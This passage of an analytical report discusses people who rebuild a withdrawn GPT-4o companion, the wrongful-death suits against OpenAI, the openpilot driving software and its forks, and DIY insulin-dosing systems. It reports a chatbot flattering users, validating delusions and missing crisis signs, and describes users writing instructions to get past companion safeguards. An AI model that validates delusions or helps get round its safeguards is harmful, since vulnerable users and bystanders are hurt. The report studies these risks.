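| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in empathy and in the overall score were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was clearly better at recognising danger, and GPT-4o at not giving advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice and GPT-5-mini 7.64. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

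Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that the users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. The scripted messages were the same whatever the model replied, and nobody built up the months of shared history that many protesters said they missed. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that most protesters had to use in place of GPT-4o. A person can reasonably prefer one model's manner even if a judge rates both models as equally empathetic.

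The crisis scores matter more in deciding whether rebuilding GPT-4o is wise. They varied about twice as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-5-mini, because GPT-4o usually responded well but occasionally responded very badly. A user can have hundreds of comforting conversations with it and learn little about those bad responses.

### Old versions through developer access

Users can get closest to GPT-4o by using the original model through OpenAI's API. Those with some technical skill can open a developer account and pay OpenAI for each message, and others can use a website that does this for them. gpt4oll advertises access through the official API, with web search and saved conversations. *Lazarus AI Chat*, a Product Hunt launch notice for a similar service, advertises the "same model you loved" and the option to import ChatGPT history.

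Wu points out that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o, the version subscribers had been using, and that chatgpt-4o-latest ended four days after the withdrawal. Since then, a website using the official API could offer nothing newer than the November 2024 snapshot. That snapshot is a real GPT-4o, but it predates the overly flattering update. It's unclear how much difference an ordinary user would notice.

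ChatGPT also ran other software around the model, including a system that rerouted emotional conversations away from it. Many protesters hated the rerouting, so its absence is part of what these services offer. A website that wants a similar safeguard presumably has to build one.

### Prompts and imported memories

Other users tried to recreate GPT-4o's personality with a different model. A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so the software around it stores instructions and notes and places them before each new message. Users can copy this text and give it to another model.

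In interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people described moving their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, usually by copying long memory logs and custom instructions. One said the companion on Grok still said all the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". Some users also repeat agreed phrases after an update to bring back the companion's old manner. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that people saved character descriptions, chat logs and snapshots of memories for the same purpose, and that many of them regarded the companion as separate from the company that ran it.

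The software used to rebuild a companion may also change its memories of the relationship. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of several programs for running companions. One, Psycheros, prompts a model to summarise conversations in the first person and to select for emotional tone and importance to the relationship. Another, Ombre-Brain, scores each memory for importance and emotion, and can archive those with low scores.

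How well a rebuild works depends on what the user valued. Names, shared jokes and past events are text, so they copy well. The model's manner depends much more on its weights. The August 2025 switch was a fairly good test of this because the model changed while people kept their accounts. Members of the community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) still reported that their companions had become unrecognisable. A user in Lai's collection, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

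Moving to a local model protects the companion from another withdrawal, but few people may be able to do it. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), about Chinese users who lost companions during a change in regulation, quotes one person who was advised to rebuild locally and replied, "I do not have a computer." People who rebuilt through another company's API controlled their own records but still depended on that company for the model.

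### Fine-tuning on old conversations

A user with a large archive of GPT-4o chats can also fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Each of the user's old messages serves as an input, and GPT-4o's reply serves as the output to imitate. In principle, this can capture some of GPT-4o's manner that a prompt misses.

The best available evidence comes from attempts to imitate people. *InterviewSim* (2026) trained a separate version of a model with 8 billion weights for each of 100 personalities, using about 1,375 questions and answers per person. The trained versions were more similar to the person than the same model given examples in its prompt (77.8% against 74.8%), but they also had a higher share of contradictions (16.6% against 13.8%). They had learned how the person talked better than what the person knew. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (Krabbe and Shi, 2026) fine-tuned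 two models of about the same size to play different personalities and found them no better at it than the originals.

A fine-tuned companion may therefore sound slightly more like GPT-4o but make more mistakes about its past conversations with the user. Combining fine-tuning with stored memories would probably help. Larger models might also do better, but few people can train one at home.

Contracts can also be an obstacle. OpenAI's *Education Terms*, for example, forbid customers to use the output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. This would apply to a company selling an imitation of GPT-4o, but hardly to one person's private companion. A repairer could avoid using GPT-4o's output by generating warm training examples with another model. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting ordinary replies as if they came from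 the user's closest friend, without changing the facts.

Safety is the bigger worry. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers weakened models' safeguards, and an archive of intimate conversations with a very agreeable model is less benign training data. If GPT-4o sometimes encouraged a user's false beliefs, the archive includes those replies, and the new model will be trained to imitate them.

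### just4o.chat and its terms

Like gpt4oll, just4o.chat offers GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but it also asks users in its terms to accept harms that the model may cause them. Providers of AI services commonly promise nothing about quality and make users responsible for what they do with the output. It is more unusual for a provider to bring back a model that its maker has withdrawn from consumers and ask those consumers to take on the risk.

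The terms' one merit is that they honestly warn readers that the model could be harmful. Readers can't learn that from an advertisement promising the model they loved. But the warning is least useful to people who are gradually becoming convinced of a delusion, who need it most. They won't recognise the delusion as the risk they accepted at sign-up, because it feels to them like a discovery.

Whether or not courts enforce such a waiver, it shows that the service anticipated the harms, so the service can't plausibly claim later that it had no reason to guard against them. A user's agreement also doesn't bind other people whom the conversations might affect.

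### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness). The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve.

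More suits followed. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them before one court and paused them until that court had a trial judge for them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that all the coordinated cases arise from GPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discussed eight of the cases, including five that involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

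Some of the alleged victims never used the product. A man named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI failed to stop the suit in April 2026, and a related one joined the coordinated cases. That month a woman sued, saying that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for a few weeks while the court considered a longer ban, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported.

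The litigation is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe, and they cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company manipulated users. The lawyers behind four of the private suits expect those suits to join the coordinated cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for reducing her medication. These newer suits concern ChatGPT as a whole, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-4o.

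All these claims remain allegations. Coordinating cases, letting a suit continue and suspending an account for a few weeks are procedural steps that don't establish that GPT-4o caused a death. The low crisis scores that Keeman and Keeman measured make it more plausible that the model missed warning signs, but a scripted test can't show what happened to a particular person.

### A loss without a say, or a recall undone

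The users' strongest argument is about how OpenAI behaved. It encouraged people to build habits around a product, removed it without warning, promised ample notice the next time and then gave 15 days. Paying customers had no vote and no way to take the model with them. Lai argues that a company that cultivates companion-like personalities should plan for how users' relationships with them end, for example by offering archives or optional access to the old model.

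Critics of GPT-4o argue that it was a faulty product and that its admirers are poorly placed to judge it. An OpenAI employee known as roon wrote in November 2025 that it was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who considers the attachment itself a danger, because a model that is good enough at pleasing people can lead them to resist its removal. This argument has some merit, but it can't settle the matter, because it would treat any protest as evidence against the protesters, and people also object when a company discontinues a good product.

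It is unclear whether the withdrawal was a safety recall. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for it and kept selling the model to developers for what will be 11 months. Those sales are difficult to justify if GPT-4o was too dangerous for the public. OpenAI could reply that a model may be acceptable for sorting invoices but not as a lonely person's confidant. That distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI didn't make it when it announced the withdrawal, and it would count heavily against services that sell the old snapshots specifically for companionship.

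Several protesters have proposed compromises. The petition *Let Users Choose* suggests limiting GPT-4o to adults, charging for it and making users responsible for their conversations. The #Keep4o Community's case file proposes a paid tier with a daily limit on use. These ideas would at least keep the model with a company that can monitor it for problems. But the case file also asks for a frozen model with "no updates, no modifications", which would prevent the company from correcting the faults that the lawsuits allege. And although users can take responsibility for risks to themselves, they can't do so for risks to other people, such as Suzanne Adams.

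On balance, the users had a good claim to longer notice, a proper explanation and help switching to a replacement. Their claim to have the same model back indefinitely was weaker, because the people who valued it most saw its benefits every day but almost none of its failures with other users.

### What each party owes if a rebuilt version causes harm

Suppose a man rebuilds GPT-4o and talks to it every night. Its replies support his belief that his neighbour is poisoning him, and he attacks the neighbour. He is responsible for the attack to the extent that he understood what he was doing. How responsible the others involved are depends mostly on how he rebuilt the model.

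If he used a website that runs an old snapshot through the API, he was talking to a model that OpenAI trained, still runs and earns money from with each reply. OpenAI also knows more than anyone about how the model fails. Under its *Business Terms*, companies that use the API must follow its usage policies, so it has some power over the website. Withdrawing the model from ChatGPT therefore didn't end OpenAI's involvement. At a minimum, it should tell such businesses plainly about the model's known weaknesses and act when somebody reports a dangerous conversation.

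The website is the repairer because it chose to offer the model to the public as a companion, and it profits from people upset by the withdrawal. It owes it to them to test the model on conversations about suicide and delusion, check their ages, tell them accurately which version they are getting and give them a way to reach a human. It also owes the neighbour a way to complain. A waiver in its terms does not replace any of these. The website should also tell customers what will happen on 14 January 2027, when they may lose the same companion again.

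If the user moved the personality to another company's model with prompts, OpenAI bears little responsibility, because it contributed only a style and some old text. The new host is responsible for how its model handles a delusion, whatever name the user has given the model. That responsibility shrinks if the user deliberately worked around the safeguards. *Large Language Lovers* describes people who wrote custom instructions to do this, such as disclaimers that they knew the relationship was a simulation. A disclaimer that was true when written may be false six months later, while it is still in the model's instructions.

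A user who fine-tuned a model on his own computer made the error worse or better himself, and nobody else could have noticed. The maker of the open-weight model can't see the conversations, and OpenAI doesn't know that the copy exists. He owes other people some caution, such as telling a friend or relative about the companion and agreeing to listen if they become worried. If he publishes the copy, he owes its users the same testing that any other repairer would.

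After the January shutdown, most users will have only these last two methods. The shutdown will end OpenAI's part in the problem, but the people most determined to keep GPT-4o will be using imitations that OpenAI cannot monitor or switch off.

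## Drivers who replace their car's driver assistance with openpilot

openpilot is free software that takes over the steering, and often the speed, of a car that someone already owns. It comes from comma.ai, a company in San Diego that the hacker George Hotz founded in 2015, and it runs on a $999 device behind the windscreen. The driver may let go of the wheel but has to keep watching the road.

Many owners install openpilot because they dislike the system their carmaker supplied. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in a Chinese motor-industry magazine, describes factory lane-keeping that acts only when the car nears the line, so the car weaves from side to side, and other factory systems that disengage in fast bends. It also mentions that Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, gave an earlier comma.ai device a good rating in 2020.

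Installing openpilot is a system repair, and a faulty repair can injure people who never chose it. The driving model is a neural network, so openpilot is AI in the narrow sense, but the code that limits the model follows fixed rules.

### How it takes over the steering and speed

The owner removes some trim near the mirror, unplugs the factory camera and connects the device with a cable made for that type of car. comma.ai estimates this takes 15 minutes. The cable gives the device access to the CAN bus, the network on which a car's computers exchange short messages. Factory lane-keeping and cruise control already use these messages to steer and change speed. openpilot sends the same kind of messages, so it needs no new motors or brakes.

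Openpilot controls both steering and speed on some cars, but on others it only steers, and the factory's adaptive cruise control brakes and keeps the distance to the car in front. A crash into the back of another vehicle may involve openpilot's braking or the carmaker's, depending on the car. Drivers can use openpilot on any road and set it to up to 90 miles per hour, although it doesn't recognise traffic lights or stop signs, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026).

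Openpilot had 73 drivers when Zaleski (2017) profiled Hotz in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*. comma.ai now advertises more than 30,000 cars on the road and over 400 million miles driven. According to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*, openpilot supports over 350 models from 27 carmakers.

A fork, such as sunnypilot or FrogPilot, is a separately maintained copy of the software. Drivers can install one by typing its web address when they set up the device, so two cars with identical devices may behave quite differently. Forks can change the display, the driving functions, the control logic or the version of the driving model. Good First Issue's *commaai repositories* listed 10,898 forks of openpilot in May 2026. Far fewer must have ever steered a car, because that figure counts every copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, including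 those people make only to suggest a small correction.

### From the camera to the wheels

The neural network takes in images of the road and outputs a proposed path for the car. comma.ai trained it on recordings of ordinary people driving, instead of labelling each stop sign and passing lane by hand. Venkat Krovi, an automotive engineer whom Zaleski interviewed, worried that it would be hard to predict how such a system would respond to a new situation.

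Other software turns the proposed path into commands for steering, accelerating and braking, which must pass a separate set of checks before they reach the car. comma.ai's undated blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes how this worked on older hardware, where the checks ran on the panda, a small processor between the main device and the CAN bus. The panda passed on control messages only while cruise control was on, and it limited how those messages could be used.

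When the driver presses the brake, the panda must immediately stop passing on control messages, whatever the neural network outputs next. The cancel button also returns control to the driver. A camera inside the car films the driver's face, and the software gives an alert if the driver seems distracted.

The checks don't assess whether a command is a good idea. They only prevent the car from changing course faster than a driver can safely react, and comma.ai gives a figure for this on its current documentation page, *Safety*. At the maximum steering that the limits allow, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance moved is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time, so:

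acceleration = 2 × 1 / 0.9² ≈ 2.5 metres per second squared

This is about a quarter of the acceleration of a falling object, and passengers would feel it. An ordinary American highway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and a Toyota RAV4 about 1.9 metres, so a centred RAV4 has roughly 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A worst-case steering fault would put its wheels on the line in just under 0.9 seconds. At 80 miles per hour, the car would travel about 30 metres in that time.

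The distance the car moves sideways grows with the square of the time. If a driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would have moved about 2.8 metres and would be almost entirely in the next lane. The limit gives an alert driver with hands near the wheel a fair chance to correct a swerve, but it offers much less protection to one who has relaxed because the product is hands-free.

### Which errors the limits catch

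comma.ai claims in the blog post that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Functional safety is an engineering term for protection against malfunctions in electronic systems. The company therefore invites people to experiment with the models, the display and the controls, provided they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone.

This design is sensible because engineers can test a short program that blocks violent swerves whatever the neural network does, while nobody can establish from the network's weights that it will never command one. The makers of the retrained language models discussed earlier had no equivalent, because it is far easier to write a fixed rule that limits a steering angle than one that identifies a harmful sentence.

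However, the limits catch only some kinds of error:

| Error by the driving model | Effect of the limits | Left to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Steers sharply for no reason | Slow the swerve to one metre in 0.9 seconds | Steering back or braking |
| Drifts gently into the next lane | None | Noticing the drift and steering back |
| Brakes hard for no reason | Reduce the braking | Pressing the accelerator |
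| Doesn't brake for a stationary car | None | Noticing the car and braking |

The limits can even make the last error worse. Weaker braking reduces the danger when the model brakes by mistake, but increases it when the car does need to stop. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes comma.ai's warnings that stationary vehicles in the same lane may affect openpilot's performance and that the software limits its own braking. If the limit were 3.5 metres per second squared and a driver could brake at 8, openpilot would need about 183 metres to stop from 80 miles per hour, while the driver would need about 80 metres.

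comma.ai answers in the post that, in a system the driver supervises, "doing nothing is always a safe option". The driver was always supposed to do the braking, so a model that fails to brake has not malfunctioned in the sense that matters for functional safety. This is consistent, but it makes the claim much narrower than it sounds. If someone installs a new model that overlooks stationary cars twice as often, the functional safety of the system is exactly what it was, and the car is more dangerous.

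The claim also depends on an attentive driver, and openpilot uses a second neural network to check that the driver is paying attention. comma.ai tells people not to weaken the driver monitoring, so it evidently regards this network as necessary for safety. Doing nothing is unsafe if the driver has fallen asleep at 80 miles per hour. On a car where openpilot only steers, it can't slow the car down. It can sound an alarm or stop steering, but 汽车商业评论 points out that suddenly giving up the steering at high speed may be a bad response.

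The current documentation is more cautious. comma.ai says that safe use of openpilot requires an alert driver but that alertness alone is not enough, and it offers no warranty that openpilot is fit for any purpose.

### The rules for forks

comma.ai sets these conditions for anyone who publishes a fork:

- The fork must not disable or weaken the driver monitoring.
- It must not disable or weaken the checks on excessive steering, acceleration and braking.
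- If it changes any of the safety code, it must keep the full set of safety tests and pass them, including new tests for whatever it changed.
- A fork with changed safety code can't use the openpilot trademark.

comma.ai bans developers who break these rules from its servers, along with their users. None of the rules requires a developer to test whether a new driving model still notices stationary vehicles.

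Some developers of forks support the rules. On its documentation page *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, sunnypilot promises that its official versions follow comma.ai's policy and warns that violations will lead to bans from both comma.ai's channels and its own. It forbids changes that keep automatic acceleration or braking on after the driver presses the brake, or that turn them back on when the driver releases the pedal.

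The Korean fork Apilot has settings that can turn cruise control back on when the driver releases the brake, for example if the car ahead is far enough away. Another setting reduces the distance to the car in front and comes with a warning about the risk of a collision. On cars with the original wiring, one of Apilot's modes also turns off the factory automatic emergency braking. In notes that mention a version from August 2023, the developer writes that comma.ai has listed Apilot as unsafe, probably because of changes to the driver monitoring. The developer advises users who have doubts to install the official version, and says that users who get banned or have an accident bear the responsibility.

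The warning is clear but, like just4o.chat's waiver, it doesn't bind anyone else, such as a person in the car in front.

A ban does little to reduce that person's risk. A banned device loses access to comma.ai's online services, but it can still steer the car. The ban also stops comma.ai from getting data from the users it most needs to know about. openpilot normally uploads recordings of the road, the car's messages and its position, which a company could use to find faults or reconstruct a crash, though users can turn uploads off. According to Apilot's notes, its uploads don't work even when the device is connected. The trademark rule is useful because it prevents developers from passing off altered safety code as comma.ai's, but people who want Apilot aren't looking for the official version.

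comma.ai makes the hardware that runs the checks, so it could presumably design a device that refuses safety code it hasn't approved and still accepts any driving model. That would enforce the rules much better than a ban. It would also make it harder for volunteers to adapt openpilot to new cars, which can require changes to the safety code, and some owners would move to other hardware. 快科技 reports that a few already run openpilot on phones. Still, the company could approve changes that pass its tests, and most drivers would probably not build their own device to avoid them.

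### The 2016 letter

In 2016 comma.ai planned to sell a finished product, the comma one, for $999. On 27 October the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent the company a letter and a formal demand for information. Fortune (2016) reported that the agency was investigating whether the device met federal regulations and could ban its sale if it was defective. Transport Topics reported that the agency's chief lawyer reminded Hotz that the company would count as a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment.

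The agency asked 15 questions, starting with how the owner installs the device. The Truth About Cars' *Hotz Cancels Comma One Autonomous Driving Device After NHTSA Information Request* (2016) reports that Hotz had until 10 November to answer or face a penalty of $21,000 a day. He also had to sign the answers under oath. The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) quotes the request, in which the agency "strongly" encouraged him to delay selling the device until he could ensure that it was safe, but did not tell him to abandon it.

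Hotz cancelled it the next day. He complained on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats and had not tried to talk with him. He wrote that he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

Commentators disagreed about who was to blame. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* described a breakdown in communication and said the agency wanted only the assurances it expected from everyone else in the industry. Brad Ideas' *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* was more sympathetic to Hotz. It argued that Tesla's Autopilot might never have started under such rules, and that comma.ai could not answer many of the questions because its system, unlike Tesla's, relied purely on machine learning. That describes the difficulty fairly but is a weak excuse, because a company that can't explain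 how its product will behave has more reason to test it before selling it.

About a month later, comma.ai released openpilot as free software, along with plans for a device that people could build around a smartphone. Anyone with the skill and a compatible Honda or Acura could now make roughly the equivalent of the comma one, and there was no finished product whose sale the agency could stop. The agency had asked for a delay and some answers. The system was now used on the road with less supervision than a delayed comma one would probably have had, though at first only in a few dozen cars.

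### What lawyers thought of the free release

Most of the lawyers interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* thought that people used openpilot's code at their own risk. comma.ai had released it under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that disclaims liability. Heather Meeker, a specialist in software law, compared open-source software to a buyer-beware purchase.

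The lawyers disagreed about whether openpilot was a product. Lawrence Rosen, another open-source specialist, thought it wasn't. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared code to instructions, which the American constitution generally protects as speech even when following them is dangerous. Larry Coben, a product liability lawyer, didn't know. Meeker warned that if a court treated openpilot as a product, giving it away would not necessarily prevent liability, because someone who hands out free lightbulbs in the street can be liable when they explode. A contract also cannot remove product liability for personal injury.

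Michael Overly, who works on software licences, pointed out that a licence binds only the person who accepts it, so someone injured by another driver's car could still sue comma.ai for negligence. John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought that Hotz should share liability with the user because he had made the code public, but accepted that responsibility becomes less clear as more developers change it.

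Much of this debate assumed that comma.ai was only publishing code. Meeker thought that Hotz could be liable if he sold a product containing it, and the company now sells a device whose main purpose is to run openpilot. An older openpilot notice, which Apilot's documentation reproduces, describes the software as alpha quality, for research only and "not a product". That is hard to reconcile with an advertisement for hands-free driving in "the car you already have". (How far American courts let a manufacturer blame later modifications is a separate question.)

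### Five crashes

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into the openpilot software and about 30,000 devices from comma.ai's last three generations (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). In all five crashes, a car with one of these devices hit a stationary or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. The agency said openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead.

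The public details are sparse. Lambert found only four of the five crashes in the agency's published data. Three of them show how different the circumstances can be:

| Place and date | Car | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, September 2025 | 2020 Honda Accord | Hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Hit a stationary police car |
| Utah, July 2026 | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Hit a stationary car at about 56 mph |

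According to a police report and lawsuit papers that Honda cited, the driver in the Missouri crash had set the cruise control to 80 miles per hour and fallen asleep. It isn't clear whether the driver monitoring was on, whether it detected that the driver was asleep, or how it responded. In the Louisiana crash, the police car was empty and had its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died. The device was apparently running FrogPilot, and comma.ai told the agency that the software seemed to come from a third party.

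The safety layer may have worked as intended in all five crashes. It was supposed to stop the car from making violent movements, and the suspected error was that the car did too little.

The crashes don't yet show that openpilot has a defect. The agency has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of them, but a device can be on without controlling anything, and the car's factory cruise control may have been handling the speed. Carmakers' own systems can also fail to stop for stationary vehicles. The NTSB, a federal body that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Fords with partial automation hit stationary vehicles on highways in Texas and Pennsylvania.

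No one can calculate a useful crash rate from five crashes and 400 million miles, because the mileage figure comes from comma.ai, people drove some of those miles by hand, and some crashes may not have been reported. Even large carmakers can be slow to learn about crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that Ford learned of the Texas crash two weeks later, from a social media post, although it was already collecting data from its cars for other purposes. comma.ai would be even less likely to hear about a crash involving a banned device.

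The investigation will examine the system's performance and its safeguards, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026). The investigation is a preliminary evaluation, which may end without action or lead to a fuller investigation and a recall. A recall would be awkward to carry out because, although comma.ai can release a corrected version of openpilot, each fork's developers would have to adopt the fix and each driver would have to install it.

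### Who answers when the car doesn't brake

The Louisiana crash could have several explanations. If FrogPilot used comma.ai's driving model unchanged and the model failed to detect the police car, the error was comma.ai's. If a change made by FrogPilot's developers delayed the braking, the error was theirs. If Toyota's cruise control was controlling the speed, the failure to brake was Toyota's, and openpilot may have contributed only by making it easier for the driver to look away.

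In each of these cases, the driver chose to install the system and is responsible for watching the road. But comma.ai can't rely on the driver's responsibility alone. It advertises that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention, and people who rarely need to intervene will predictably watch less carefully. As 汽车商业评论 argues, a driver's trust grows with every uneventful trip, but those trips teach the driver very little about what the system does when a car has stopped in the lane. A company that profits from this trust owes its customers monitoring that works when the trust is misplaced, and evidence that it has tested the combination on each type of car.

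Developers of an openpilot fork are less accountable if they follow the rules and charge nothing, but they should still test a changed model on stationary vehicles before publishing it. Those who weaken driver monitoring or the brake response are more accountable, because they knew which protection they were removing.

Carmakers are the least able to prevent any of this. Toyota, for example, didn't choose openpilot and can't correct it, though it can explain how its own cruise control behaved.

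Investigators can assign these shares only if they know which software was running and whether openpilot, the factory system or the driver controlled the speed. comma.ai could make its devices keep a local record of both. The record would survive a ban and would need to be uploaded only after a crash. Drivers could still choose their own models, and the family of someone in the other car would have a better chance of finding out what happened.

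## Patients who run their own insulin-dosing software

Some people with type 1 diabetes connect a phone or small computer to their insulin pumps and let free software operate them, much as openpilot's users do with their cars. The best-known programs are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop. These are mostly rule-based controllers, not AI in the narrow sense, because they calculate doses from programmers' formulas and each patient's settings. Installing one is still a system repair, since it replaces whatever controlled the pump's doses before. Researchers have tested these systems in randomised trials, which provide much firmer evidence than a few crashes or a leaderboard.

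### How the software chooses a dose

In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so patients have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, and years of high glucose damage the blood vessels and kidneys. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to a seizure, a coma or death. The right dose varies with food, exercise, illness and stress, and a sleeping patient can't adjust it.

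An automated system has three parts. A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor under the skin that sends a reading about every five minutes. A pump delivers insulin through the skin, as a slow background supply, called the basal rate, and as larger doses for meals. An algorithm uses the sensor readings to forecast the patient's glucose and adjust the pump. Most systems are hybrids, so the patient still has to enter meals.

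Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, describe how Loop, an iPhone app, makes its forecast. The patient enters how far one unit of insulin lowers their glucose and how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Suppose these are 50 mg/dL and 10 grams, so each gram raises glucose by 5 mg/dL. If the patient's glucose is 160, with 30 grams of carbohydrate still to absorb and 2 units of insulin still to act, the basic forecast is:

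160 + (30 × 5) − (2 × 50) = 210 mg/dL

With a target of 110, the patient's glucose needs to fall by 100, which takes 2 more units of insulin. Loop usually delivers them by temporarily raising the basal rate, and it recalculates as new readings arrive. It also adjusts its forecast for the recent trend in glucose and for errors in its earlier forecasts.

The dose is only as accurate as the settings. If one unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 80, the extra 2 units will lower it by 160 instead of 100. Loop can cut the basal rate when it detects the fall, but it can't remove insulin that the pump has already delivered. Some newer versions of the OpenAPS algorithm automatically recalculate the patient's sensitivity from recent doses and readings. These versions are adaptive, but they aren't learned models like openpilot's.

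### Why patients didn't wait

Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand started the OpenAPS project in 2014 (Herzog, Busch and colleagues, 2020, *Survey about do-it-yourself closed loop systems in the treatment of diabetes*). Users needed a compatible pump and sensor, a small computer and a radio transmitter. AndroidAPS later ran the same algorithm on an ordinary phone. Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers developed Loop separately in 2015. The first commercial hybrid system gained US approval in 2016 but didn't reach Germany until September 2019.

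The early systems depended on a security weakness. Loop first worked with certain Medtronic pumps because they accepted insecure remote commands, which a small radio device called a RileyLink relayed from the phone. A stranger could have used the same weakness to control a patient's pump. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, note that security experts had drawn attention to such faults and that the manufacturer had issued a bulletin about some devices. Oliver and colleagues recommended replacing the old pumps with modern ones and tested connections. Two of the five authors worked for Roche Diabetes Care and Dexcom, which sell diabetes devices, but the advice was still sensible.

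Commercial systems are now much easier to get, but some patients still prefer community-built ones, partly because they are tired of counting carbohydrates at every meal. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians and community developers, reports that no commercial system had regulatory clearance to run without meal entries, whereas people could already use OpenAPS this way. It cites early results from CLOSE-IT, a trial in which adults used AndroidAPS with meal entries for 12 weeks. Half then stopped entering meals for another 12 weeks. They ended with glucose in the target range 66% of the time, slightly less than the 69% for those who continued.

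### The randomised trials

The largest randomised test of these systems is the CREATE trial, published in 2022. The researchers assigned 44 people to a modified version of AndroidAPS and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. Half were children aged 7 to 15, and the adults were aged up to 70. The main measure was time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

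After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours and 21 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems.

The comparison group then switched to the automated system for another 24 weeks. Over the whole study, automation raised time in range by about 12 points, again with no severe lows. Six more people withdrew, all from the group that had switched. Three had hardware problems, two preferred their old treatment and one had skin irritation.

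Nanayakkara, Sharifi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System in Adults*, ran a crossover trial in which 20 adults each used both AndroidAPS and an ordinary pump for four weeks. Time in range was 76.6% with AndroidAPS and 58.0% with the pump, and nobody had a severe low. The difference is larger than CREATE's, but the comparison was easier. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, point out that the pump treatment didn't include a continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from the sensor and not the algorithm. They also caution that the trial was small, short and closely supervised.

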